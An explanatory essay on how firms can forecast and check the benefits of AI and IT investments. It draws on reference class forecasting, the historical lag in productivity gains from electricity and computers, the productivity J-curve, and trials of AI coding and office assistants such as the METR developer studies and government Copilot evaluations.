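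An IT project's costs are recorded in invoices and timesheets, but measuring its benefits requires knowing what would have happened without it. Ward and colleagues describe the business case for a new call centre system at a mobile phone company. The set-up cost was £945,000, and the forecast benefits were £1.8 million a year. The company expected £690,000 of this to come from avoiding 1.5 million return calls a year after failed service calls, at £0.46 each, which it could check by counting the calls. But the largest benefit, £875,000, depended on keeping 1,750 customers a year who would otherwise have left because of poor service. To check that number, the company would need to know why each customer had stayed, when prices, advertising and competitors' offers would also have changed.

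Benefits also tend to arrive after the project team has moved on. *Achieving strategic benefits from business IT projects* reports a survey in which firms used their business cases much less once they had approved a project. Ward and colleagues found that most organisations review a finished project's time, cost and technical quality, but fewer than half formally assess its value. Among the less successful organisations, those that overstated benefits to win funding were the least likely to check the outcome. They may have had the most to hide, or they may have seen the business case as a formality.

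During a project, managers seem to give cost more weight than benefits. In *Benefit Considerations in Project Decisions*, Tanilkan and Hannay asked 45 software professionals what had influenced the main decisions on one of their projects. Time, cost and scope had mattered significantly more than benefits, although the respondents thought benefits should have mattered more than cost. They were attending a webinar on failed projects and the survey steered them towards troubled ones, so the answers may not apply to projects that go well. The paper gives the example of a Norwegian agency that stopped a €400 million IT programme after spending about €180 million. Professionals admired the decision, but the official reason was poor cost control, and it was unclear whether anyone had considered if the benefits were on track.

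Research has the same gap. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked firms for forecast and actual costs and benefits. They report analyses of costs for 4,677 projects, schedules for 962 and effort for 158, but no analysis of benefits. A finance director therefore has far less evidence for correcting a forecast of AI's benefits than for correcting a forecast of its costs.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting means correcting a forecast by the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. It takes what Kahneman called the "outside view" of a project instead of the inside view. *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, British guidance on estimating transport costs, lets officials use the method to decide how much to add to a cost estimate.

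The forecaster first chooses a class of completed projects, which must include failures. The class must be narrow enough that its projects resemble the new one, but wide enough to contain a useful number of cases. Suppose the example firm, which forecast a benefit of $5 million a year from its AI assistant, finds 20 earlier roll-outs of office software at similar companies.

It then divides each project's realised benefit by its forecast benefit and sorts the ratios from worst to best. For example, 20 projects might have ratios of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 0.6.

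Finally, it decides how sure it wants to be of meeting the corrected forecast, and reads off the ratio that this share of past projects reached:

| Share of past projects that did at least this well | Ratio | Corrected benefit ($m a year) | NPV ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | −3.0 |

A large firm with dozens of such projects can use the average, because good and bad results will largely cancel out. A firm that could not survive a failure should choose a more cautious row. The project needs 26% of its forecast benefit to break even, and four of the 20 earlier projects in the list fell short of that, so the chance of a loss is about 20%.

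The method corrects forecasting errors without having to explain them, so it works whether they came from optimism, dishonesty or selection. But people can anticipate the correction. A department that knows the finance team will multiply every forecast by 0.6 can forecast $8.3 million when it expects $5 million. The correction also depends heavily on the choice of class, and reasonable people can disagree about which class to use.

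HM Treasury publishes standard corrections to project estimates for officials who lack good data of their own, based on a study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002). Under the *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, officials add between 10% and 200% to the capital cost of equipment and development projects, the category that covers new IT systems, and between 10% and 54% to their duration. For outsourcing, they add up to 41% to operating costs. The upper figures are the average overruns of past projects against their outline business cases. According to the official summary of the *Green Book supplementary guidance*, officials should also adjust benefits, but it gives standard percentages only for cost and time.

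### What the corrections do to the example

In the example, the NPV depends heavily on which category the AI roll-out falls into. If it counts as a development project, adding 200% to its $3 million initial cost cuts the NPV from $14.1 million to $8.1 million. If it counts as outsourcing, adding 41% to the licence fees cuts it only to $13.3 million.

Benefits matter more than either. With McKinsey's 56% shortfall, the firm receives 44% of the forecast benefit:

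NPV = 18.95 × 0.44 − 4.90 = 3.4

The project would still be worth $3.4 million, about a quarter of the forecast. With the 17% shortfall for software projects, it would be worth $10.8 million. The difference is larger than the effect of tripling the initial cost, and it depends entirely on which of two poorly documented averages the firm uses.

If the benefits fall short by 56% and the roll-out also costs 45% more than planned, the NPV drops to $2.1 million. With benefits that low, the firm loses money if the roll-out costs more than 2.15 times its estimate. By the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted, about one IT project in ten overruns by that much.

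### How well IT projects match AI projects

The main objection to using these records is that many firms rent AI instead of building it. A company that pays a monthly fee per user can start with a few teams and cancel if the results are poor. FiReControl wasted £482 million partly because nobody could use any of it until most of it was built. McKinsey's averages also cover projects with budgets above $15 million, which is five times the initial cost in the example.

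However, the delay from running a pilot can cancel out the value of being able to quit cheaply. Suppose the example firm could run a one-year pilot that revealed exactly how large the benefit would be. Using the 20 ratios above, it would avoid the four loss-making outcomes, which is worth about $0.6 million on average. But waiting a year for most of the gains in the other 16 cases would cost about as much. A three-month pilot would cost much less in delay. The option to quit is worth more when the margin for error is thinner, as it was for Forrester's hypothetical Copilot customer, which needed 46% of its forecast benefit to break even.

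A short pilot can mislead, though, because people are often enthusiastic about a new tool at first. Ward and colleagues describe a test that dealt with this problem. Thomson's Holidays, a British tour operator, tried an online booking system in a representative sample of travel agencies for several months while similar agencies kept booking by phone. The pilot agencies handled 30% more business on average, which the company used to justify installing the system everywhere. Such a comparison is easy to set up with an AI subscription, as long as managers don't give the tool only to staff who ask for it.

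Subscriptions also cover only part of the cost. In the example, the $3 million roll-out is about 60% of the total, and the firm cannot get it back by cancelling the licences. When a firm connects AI to its own databases, customer records and payment systems, it takes on the dependencies between components that Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame for extreme overruns. The cost record of earlier IT projects seems a fair guide for that kind of work, but HM Treasury's outsourcing category is a closer match for a chat assistant that runs in a web browser.

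Renting the software does much less to protect the benefits. Ward and colleagues argue that firms often miss their forecasts because they don't understand which working practices have to change to produce the benefits, and a firm has to make those changes whether it buys or rents the system. An AI assistant may even be harder to assess than the mobile phone company's call centre, because it saves a few minutes on many different tasks instead of removing a cost that the firm can count.

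AI could also do better than older IT because the vendor may improve the model during the contract at no extra charge, whereas a firm that commissioned its own system usually had to pay for improvements.

A firm's own earlier software subscriptions may therefore be a better reference class than McKinsey's large projects, because they involve the same staff, managers and forecasting habits, and a similar way of paying. But the firm can use them only if it recorded what each subscription was supposed to achieve and later checked whether it did. HM Treasury advises officials to match the effort they put into a business case to the size and risk of the proposal, and by that standard a full review of every small subscription would be excessive. Recording the forecast and measuring the outcome once would be enough to start a list like the 20 ratios above.

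## Why gains from a general-purpose technology arrive late

A firm that measures each project's outcome only once has to choose the date well. Gains from ordinary office software may show within months, but AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity and computers are the usual examples, and American firms used both for decades before productivity growth picked up. That history is a reason for patience with AI, but it also lets the manager of a failing project claim that it is too early to tell.

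### What factory owners did with electric motors

In a short 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, about 20 years after Edison's lightbulb. David was writing about 20 years after the first microprocessor, when his readers were wondering where the gains from computers were.

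*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors had to replace. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were working, and if a shaft broke, production in that room stopped until someone repaired it.

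Most early buyers of large motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement next to the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained cheap water power from a dam upriver, but nobody on the factory floor worked differently. In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The big change was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor.

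Unit drive saved some energy, but its larger benefit was that owners could lay out a factory to suit the work. They could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, build on one storey with lighter walls because no shafts hung from above, and rewire one department without stopping the others. Owners of old multi-storey mills had to rebuild them to do any of this.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, blame the delay largely on older factory buildings that still worked. Suppose an existing steam mill spends $10 on wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would spend $8, plus $3 a unit to repay the cost of building it, for a total of $11. A new steam mill would also cost $3 a unit to build, for a total of $13, so anyone starting from scratch would choose the electric design. But the owner of the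 existing mill has already paid for it, and switching would raise the cost per unit from $10 to $11. It makes sense to wait until the old mill wears out or its running costs rise above $11.

Electricity became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators. Industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices in the decade to 1920, partly because mass immigration from Europe had stopped. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plant, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

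Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. According to Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 52% over the next ten years.

There is fairly good evidence that factory redesign, and not just the purchase of motors, brought the gains. David and Wright found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, so an invention in one or two industries is unlikely to be the cause. Industries that electrified more also made larger savings in capital. But David and Wright doubt that electricity alone produced the gains. Higher wages pushed employers to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, and other methods such as Ford's moving assembly line spread in the same years. Without those changes, the gains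 might have come later or been smaller.

### Computers and the length of the window

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity had grown by about 1.5% a year since the mid-1970s. From 1995 to 2004 it grew roughly twice as fast.

That revival does not by itself show that firms' computer projects had paid off. Fernald and Ramnath (2003), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, wrote that it was unresolved whether the acceleration came from industries that made information technology or from those that used it. If a chip factory doubles its output per worker, national productivity rises even if the offices that buy the chips become no more productive.

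Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, compared growth in computer capital with growth in output at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one-year intervals, computers earned a normal return, about what their share of costs would predict. Over intervals of five to seven years, their contribution to output was up to five times larger. For example, if computers make up 1% of a firm's costs, 10% more computer capital would raise output by about 0.1% over one year and by up to 0.5% over the longer intervals.

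Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that firms which buy computers also reorganise, which takes years, so a one-year comparison captures little of the reorganisation's effect. The larger return measured over longer periods therefore reflects the computers, training and redesign together, and a firm that bought only the computers should not expect it. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Computation*, they argue that this organisational spending strongly influences what computers are worth to a firm. They also conclude that the gains appeared in firms' own figures well before they reached the national statistics.

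Errors in firms' records of their computers could produce part of the same pattern. If the records were so inaccurate that a one-year comparison picked up only a third of the true effect, a seven-year comparison would pick up about 78%, assuming growth varies independently from year to year, because real changes accumulate over the years and recording errors do not. The estimate would more than double even if the gains were not delayed. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, an earlier draft with 600 firms, gave returns two to five times greater over seven years than over one. Recording errors could account for the lower end of that range, but a fivefold difference is harder to explain this way.

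### Investment that the accounts leave out

When staff spend a month redesigning how a firm handles orders, accountants record their pay as a running cost, even though the redesigned process is an asset. Economists call such assets, which also include training and data, intangible capital. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) work out how omitting intangible capital affects measured total factor productivity (TFP).

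The omission has two effects. Statisticians miss some output, because the firm is making an asset for itself as well as goods for sale. Later they miss an input, because the finished asset helps to produce those goods. Let Y be recorded output, I the new intangible capital that firms build in a year and z its price. Let U be the existing stock of such capital, and r what each unit of it contributes to output in a year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the error as:

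measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rU / Y) × g(U) − (zI / Y) × g(I)

Here g(U) and g(I) are the growth rates of the stock and the investment. When a new technology arrives, firms invest heavily while the stock is still too small to contribute much, so the missing output outweighs the missing input and measured growth is too low. Once investment levels off or falls, the missing input outweighs the missing output and measured growth is too high. The error disappears if the stock and the investment settle at the same steady growth rate. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises above its starting point, like the letter J.

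A small case makes the sizes clearer. A firm with a fixed workforce and fixed equipment produces $100 million a year. In years 1 and 2 it takes staff away from ordinary work to redesign its processes, at a cost of $4 million a year in lost output. Each dollar of redesign then adds ten cents a year to output, and the firm is otherwise no more efficient than before. Because U × g(U) is just the change in U over the year, the formula reduces to (r × change in U − z × change in I) / Y, where Y is the previous year's output. In millions of dollars:

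| Year | Output given up for redesign | Output added by earlier redesign | Recorded output | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | | |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 96.0 | −4.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 96.4 | +0.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 100.8 | +4.6% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 100.8 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst would report a slump from year 1 alone and a boom from year 3 alone. Most of the boom comes from staff returning to their normal jobs. The lasting rise in recorded output is only 0.8%, a 10% return on the $8 million the firm spent.

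Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure if it counted the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software. In the 2018 version of their paper, software accounts for more of the effect than hardware. The estimate is large partly because of how they value this capital, which no accounts record. They compare firms' stock market value with the assets on their books, and treat the extra value that accompanies each dollar of computer or software investment as a sign of hidden capital. An earlier study they cite put the market value of a dollar of computer capital at up to $11.80, with a standard error of about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20.

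Investors also pay more for a firm that can keep competitors out, and sometimes they are too optimistic. A method that estimates intangible capital from share prices would count either as capital. A fall in share prices could then erase much of the estimated capital even if firms were still using their software just as well. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

### When output really falls

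The firm in the table lost no efficiency, since it exchanged $4 million of goods for $4 million of better processes. Disruption does reduce efficiency, because staff make mistakes with an unfamiliar tool, run the old and new systems side by side, and send orders out late. If disruption caused $1 million of the $4 million lost in year 1, that $1 million produced no better processes and true TFP fell by 1%. American factories that adopted AI recorded an early dip in measured productivity, which could reflect either investment in better processes or disruption.

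If a firm keeps timesheets, they can separate investment from disruption. Hours recorded for training, redesign and data cleanup are investment, while hours spent correcting errors or entering the same order twice are disruption. Share prices can't separate the two, because the market-value estimates in the 2018 version combine intangible capital with adjustment costs.

Both belong among the costs in a business case, because the firm pays for them however economists classify them. Forrester counted such staff time in its Copilot projection. When a business case lists only licences, reviewers later blame the technology for a cost that the forecast should have included.

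### A two-year delay in the worked example

The example firm expected its $5 million a year from the first day. Suppose the benefit is real but begins only in year 3, while the firm pays for licences throughout:

NPV = −3.0 − 0.5 × (0.909 + 0.826 + 0.751 + 0.683 + 0.621) + 5.0 × (0.751 + 0.683 + 0.621) = 5.4

The NPV falls from $14.1 million to $5.4 million, although the forecast of the annual benefit was exactly right. Other delays give these results:

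| Delay before the full benefit begins | NPV ($m) | Share of the remaining benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 26% |
| 1 year | 9.5 | 34% |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 48% |
| 3 years | 1.6 | 75% |
| 4 years | −1.8 | more than 100% |

Delay also leaves the firm less room for other errors. With McKinsey's 56% benefit shortfall, the project is still profitable if gains begin at once, but it loses about $0.4 million if they begin two years late. The payback period lengthens from eight months to almost three years.

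Much of the reduction in NPV comes from the five-year limit. If the assistant delivered five full years of benefits after the delay, and the firm paid for licences for seven years, the NPV would be $10.2 million. Whether to count the extra years depends on whether the redesigned work will outlast the current software. A simpler way of approving invoices might still be useful after the software is replaced, but training in one vendor's menus probably won't be.

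Two years with no benefit is worse than the record for computers, which earned a normal return even within a year. But their larger gains took five to seven years to appear, so a five-year business case would have missed some of them.

### Telling a delay from a failure

At the end of year 1, a project that will pay in year 3 and one that will never pay have the same accounts. Waiting does provide information, though slowly. Suppose the example firm thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant will eventually work. It also expects that, if it does work, the gains have a 20% chance of showing within one year, 50% within two and 80% within three. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it works after n years without a gain is:

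0.6 × (1 − chance of a gain by year n) / [0.6 × (1 − chance of a gain by year n) + 0.4]

This is 55% after one year, 43% after two and 23% after three, so one disappointing year is only weak evidence of failure, while a third is strong evidence. But the calculation works only if the firm writes down at the start when it expects the gains, because a manager who can move the date every year will never have to admit failure.

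Renewals are poor evidence that a tool works, because a firm can have good reason to renew even when the project has probably failed. After two years without gains, the chance that they will arrive during year 3 is about 26%. That chance is worth $1.3 million on average, and another year's licences cost $0.5 million, so the firm should renew.

Redesign work at the firm is better evidence that gains are coming. The J-curve attributes low measured productivity to high unrecorded investment, so it doesn't explain low productivity at a firm that has bought licences and changed nothing else. Such a firm is like the Taftville mill, which had a new motor and the old shafts. If timesheets show no hours spent on redesign, the gains are not coming.

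A firm can also compare departments that redesigned their work early with those that did not. A department that rebuilt its work around the assistant two years ago should be ahead of departments that only received logins, and a new office with no old habits to unlearn should be ahead of both. Where redesign came first, time per task and error rates should improve before profit does. If the department that went furthest has not improved even on its own tasks, more time is unlikely to help the rest.

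Across many firms, gains should grow with the years since adoption, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers. Researchers also have to track firms that gave up on the technology because of poor results. If those firms drop out of the data, long-term users will look more successful than recent adopters even if no firm gained more in year five than in year one.

How widely gains spread across industries is a further sign. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished yeast-like growth, which raises all industries together, from mushroom-like growth, which springs up in scattered places. David and Wright found broad growth in the 1920s, while Harberger's figures for the 1970s and 1980s showed scattered growth. One would expect scattered gains either if a technology suits a few industries very well or if most industries have not yet redesigned their work, so this test is informative only late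 in the technology's adoption.

### Short surges and surges that never came

The American economist Robert Gordon doubts that large gains are still to come. He argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing changed nearly all of daily life, while computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work. In his view, the revival in productivity growth that began in 1995 was the delayed gain from computers, and it lasted less than a decade.

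The later figures fit Gordon's view at least as well as they fit a delay. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a set of lecture slides, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. Syverson treats a slowdown during rapid progress in machine learning as a puzzle that intangible investment might help explain. Gordon would say that the promise was exaggerated. Erik Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that US private nonfarm business productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to the end of 2029. Even if Brynjolfsson wins, the result won't show how much of the growth came from AI.

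Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, estimated that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's engine of the 1760s, while electricity took about 40 years. Computers were already adding more to American growth before 1995 than steam had at its peak, so Crafts asked why economists had expected so much so soon. If the lags are getting shorter, 40 years is far too long to allow for AI, which runs on computers and networks that firms already own and needs no new factory buildings.

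Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the lags depend on the starting date chosen. The lag for computing, measured to the productivity revival of 1995, is 24 years from the first microprocessor in 1971 but about 50 years from the first general-purpose electronic computers of the 1940s, which is longer than the lag for electricity.

The larger weakness in the historical argument is that economists chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, and so left out technologies whose expected gains never arrived. In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and nuclear power went on to supply about a fifth of American electricity without making it cheap. Australia's stock exchange announced in 2017 that it would rebuild its settlement system on blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. It halted the project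 in 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. Five years into either effort, someone could have explained the lack of gains by saying that general-purpose technologies take time.

Other scholars' lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to include lasers, railways and the factory system, and David and Wright suspect that history has been too short for so many separate revolutions. A firm that starts from a 60% chance of success because AI resembles electricity is basing its estimate on technologies that succeeded. The right comparison is with all technologies that looked as promising as AI at the same age, including the ones that disappointed. If that lowers the starting chance to 30%, then after two years without a gain the chance that the project will ever work is about 18%, compared with 43% for a starting chance of 60%.

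## From time saved on a task to money earned by the firm

Most AI business cases start from the time a tool saves on one task. A tool that cuts the time for drafting a letter by 40% doesn't cut the firm's costs by 40%, because staff also do other work, some never use the tool, and staff don't turn every minute saved into something the firm can sell.

### The chain from task to firm

A firm's yearly gain is a product, much like the ones economists use to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy:

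gain = payroll × (share of work affected × time saved on it − checking time) × share of staff using the tool × pass-through − licences

Training is mostly a one-off cost, which the example firm with 1,000 office staff includes in its $3 million roll-out. Suppose the firm based its forecast on a test in which the assistant cut the time for drafting and summarising by 40%, and that this work fills an eighth of the week. Multiplying the two gives the 5% it forecast. The table adds the steps that the forecast left out, with invented but moderate values:

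| Step | Assumption | Share of payroll | Value ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 40% of an eighth of the work | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| Checking | 1% of each user's week (24 minutes) | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Use | 60% of staff | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| Pass-through | 50% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Licences | $0.5 million a year | | 0.7 |

A 40% gain on the task shrinks to 1.2% of payroll, just below the 1.3% the firm needs to break even. The project therefore loses about $0.3 million over five years, even though the test measured the time saved correctly. Cancelling the 400 unused licences would save $0.2 million a year and leave the firm about $0.4 million ahead.

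Small errors also compound. If the share of work, the time saved, the share of users and the pass-through each fall a fifth short of the forecast, the firm gets 41% (0.8⁴) of the benefit it expected, before subtracting checking costs.

How much a firm earns from saved time depends on what it can do with that time. A consultancy that pays staff $50 an hour and bills clients $150 gains $150 from every freed hour it can sell, three times the figure in a business case based on wages. If it can't find more work, finishing jobs faster reduces its hourly billings. A firm with a fixed amount of work gains only if it cuts hours or avoids hiring. If each of 1,000 employees saves 5% of their time, or 24 minutes a day, the total equals the work of 50 people, but no single job disappears.

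### Developers who expected to be faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that recorded forecasts before the work began. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed bug fixes and new features they already wanted to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and earned $150 an hour.

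The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them more for accurate predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
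| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The margin of error on the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts every forecast. The developers' predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they misjudged only AI's contribution. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed may have made the same mistake.

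Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, and to how well the developers already knew them. They think AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

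Later results suggest a speed-up instead. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both margins of error extend to a 9% slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, gives an overall speed-up of about 6%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

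METR considers its own figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, so a firm that applied the 19% slowdown to current tools would be making a forecasting error.

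Any firm that wants to measure its gains will face the same difficulty. The staff who benefit most from AI will be the least willing to work without it for a comparison, so the best time to run one is before they get used to the tool.

### Office assistants in government

Governments have published more about their trials of AI office assistants than most companies have. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 British government employees who had Copilot for three months in late 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, slightly more than the 24 minutes the example firm forecast. Analysts calculated this average from the midpoints of the time bands that 7,115 people picked in a survey at the end of the trial, and nobody timed the work or measured the output.

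The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the same trial and used a stricter method, described in its report *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For one week, staff recorded in a diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use the result, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted all the time spent on it as a loss. The remaining savings were small for most tasks and largest for writing, while scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot.

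The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, Copilot users produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate, although the diaries had suggested that Copilot might save time on it. Eleven people are too few to settle how Copilot affects either task, but the conflict between the diaries and the Excel results is a reason to distrust self-reported savings.

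The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. The evaluation was not mainly designed to measure productivity, so it can't rule out a gain. A separate trial at the Department for Work and Pensions was more positive, and *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Arzilli, Lynch and Page) reports savings of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. That trial focused on central-office staff (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*), so the figure may not apply to the department's frontline workers.

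The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) compared what staff expected with what they experienced in a 14-week trial. Of the 218 volunteers, 100 answered matching surveys before and after. Afterwards, 59% said that Copilot had helped with at most a quarter of their weekly work. Before the trial, only 6% had expected it to be of little or no use, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. The share who felt negative about using Copilot rose from zero to 21%. Disappointment was probably greater than these figures suggest, because people who disliked the tool tended to stop answering the surveys.

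The Treasury was partly to blame. Its security rules limited what Copilot could do, staff found little time to learn the tool, and many wanted training closer to their own work.

The share of staff using the tool in these trials also depends heavily on how use is defined. The Government Digital Service reports that up to 83% of licence holders were active, but it counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. At the Australian Treasury, only 22% used it four or more times a week. Across the whole Australian government, two thirds of participants used it a few times a week or less, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*.

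The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would need to move only 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of the licence. By the same reasoning, the example firm needs about 12 minutes a week from each employee, because a licence costs $500 and an employee $100,000. Including the cost of the roll-out raises this to 31 minutes. If only half the time saved becomes useful work, the firm needs 62 minutes, and if only 60% of staff also use the tool, each user has to save more than an hour and 40 minutes. A vendor that quotes only the licence figure may be right about the licence, but it leaves out the roll-out, the saved time that doesn't become useful work, and the staff who don't use the tool.

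### A success in customer support

The best-known success comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of customer-support agents at a software company. Agents with an AI chat assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) summarises the gain as up to about 36% for the least skilled workers and minimal for the most experienced.

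This job is unusually well suited to turning time saved into money earned. Agents spend most of their time on conversations that the assistant can help with, and there is usually another customer waiting, so they fill the time they save with more work. Problems resolved per hour is also a better measure than estimated minutes saved, because it already accounts for the time agents spend reading and correcting the AI's suggestions.

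Even here, whether the time saved becomes money depends on the employer. If the number of customer problems stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer agent hours (1 − 1/1.15), but it saves money only if it cuts paid hours or has the team handle growth without hiring. If support agents make up a tenth of the firm's payroll, it can save at most about 1.3% of total payroll.

### How much reached pay in Denmark

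Danish workers reported smaller gains outside such favourable settings. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Users said they saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, about an hour a week, while experiments in some of the same occupations often found gains above 15%.

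The gap exists partly because the typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day. Experimenters also tend to pick the jobs where AI helps most and to give people more support than they would get at work. Average time savings ranged from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not.

Humlum and Vestergaard then matched the survey with official records of pay and hours. They compared how these changed for users and non-users after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found no difference, with a margin of error that excludes average effects above 1%. They estimate that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay.

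Pass-through can also mean the share of the gain from time saved that reaches wages, but a business case needs the share that reaches the firm. Low pass-through to wages could benefit employers, who may have kept the rest.

The updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows pay and hours to December 2024 and rules out effects above 2%. Employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, even where employers also paid for training and company chatbots. Employers therefore don't seem to have used any gain to cut labour costs, which leaves more output, better output or no gain at all. The researchers could not tell which, because their financial data on firms ended in 2022.

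### Where the saved time goes

In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. A Korean survey suggests that less of the saved time goes into work. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 workers how AI had changed the hours and output of each of their tasks. People who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time, but the correlation between time saved and extra output was practically zero (0.008).

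Suh and Oh's figures only partly support their conclusion that workers take the gains mainly as leisure during working hours. On-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points of working time, about a third of the time saved. Output could have risen even with a correlation near zero, which means only that people who saved more time didn't report larger increases in output. If workers guessed both numbers, their errors would weaken any real link between them.

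The difference between the two countries may come from how the questions were worded. The Danish survey asked people directly what they did with the time they saved, and few employees like to admit that they used it to rest.

Some of the time saved goes into checking and rework. In Humlum and Vestergaard's update, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described were reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% were fitting AI into existing work. AI can also create work for people who don't use it. One in ten teachers who had not used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it.

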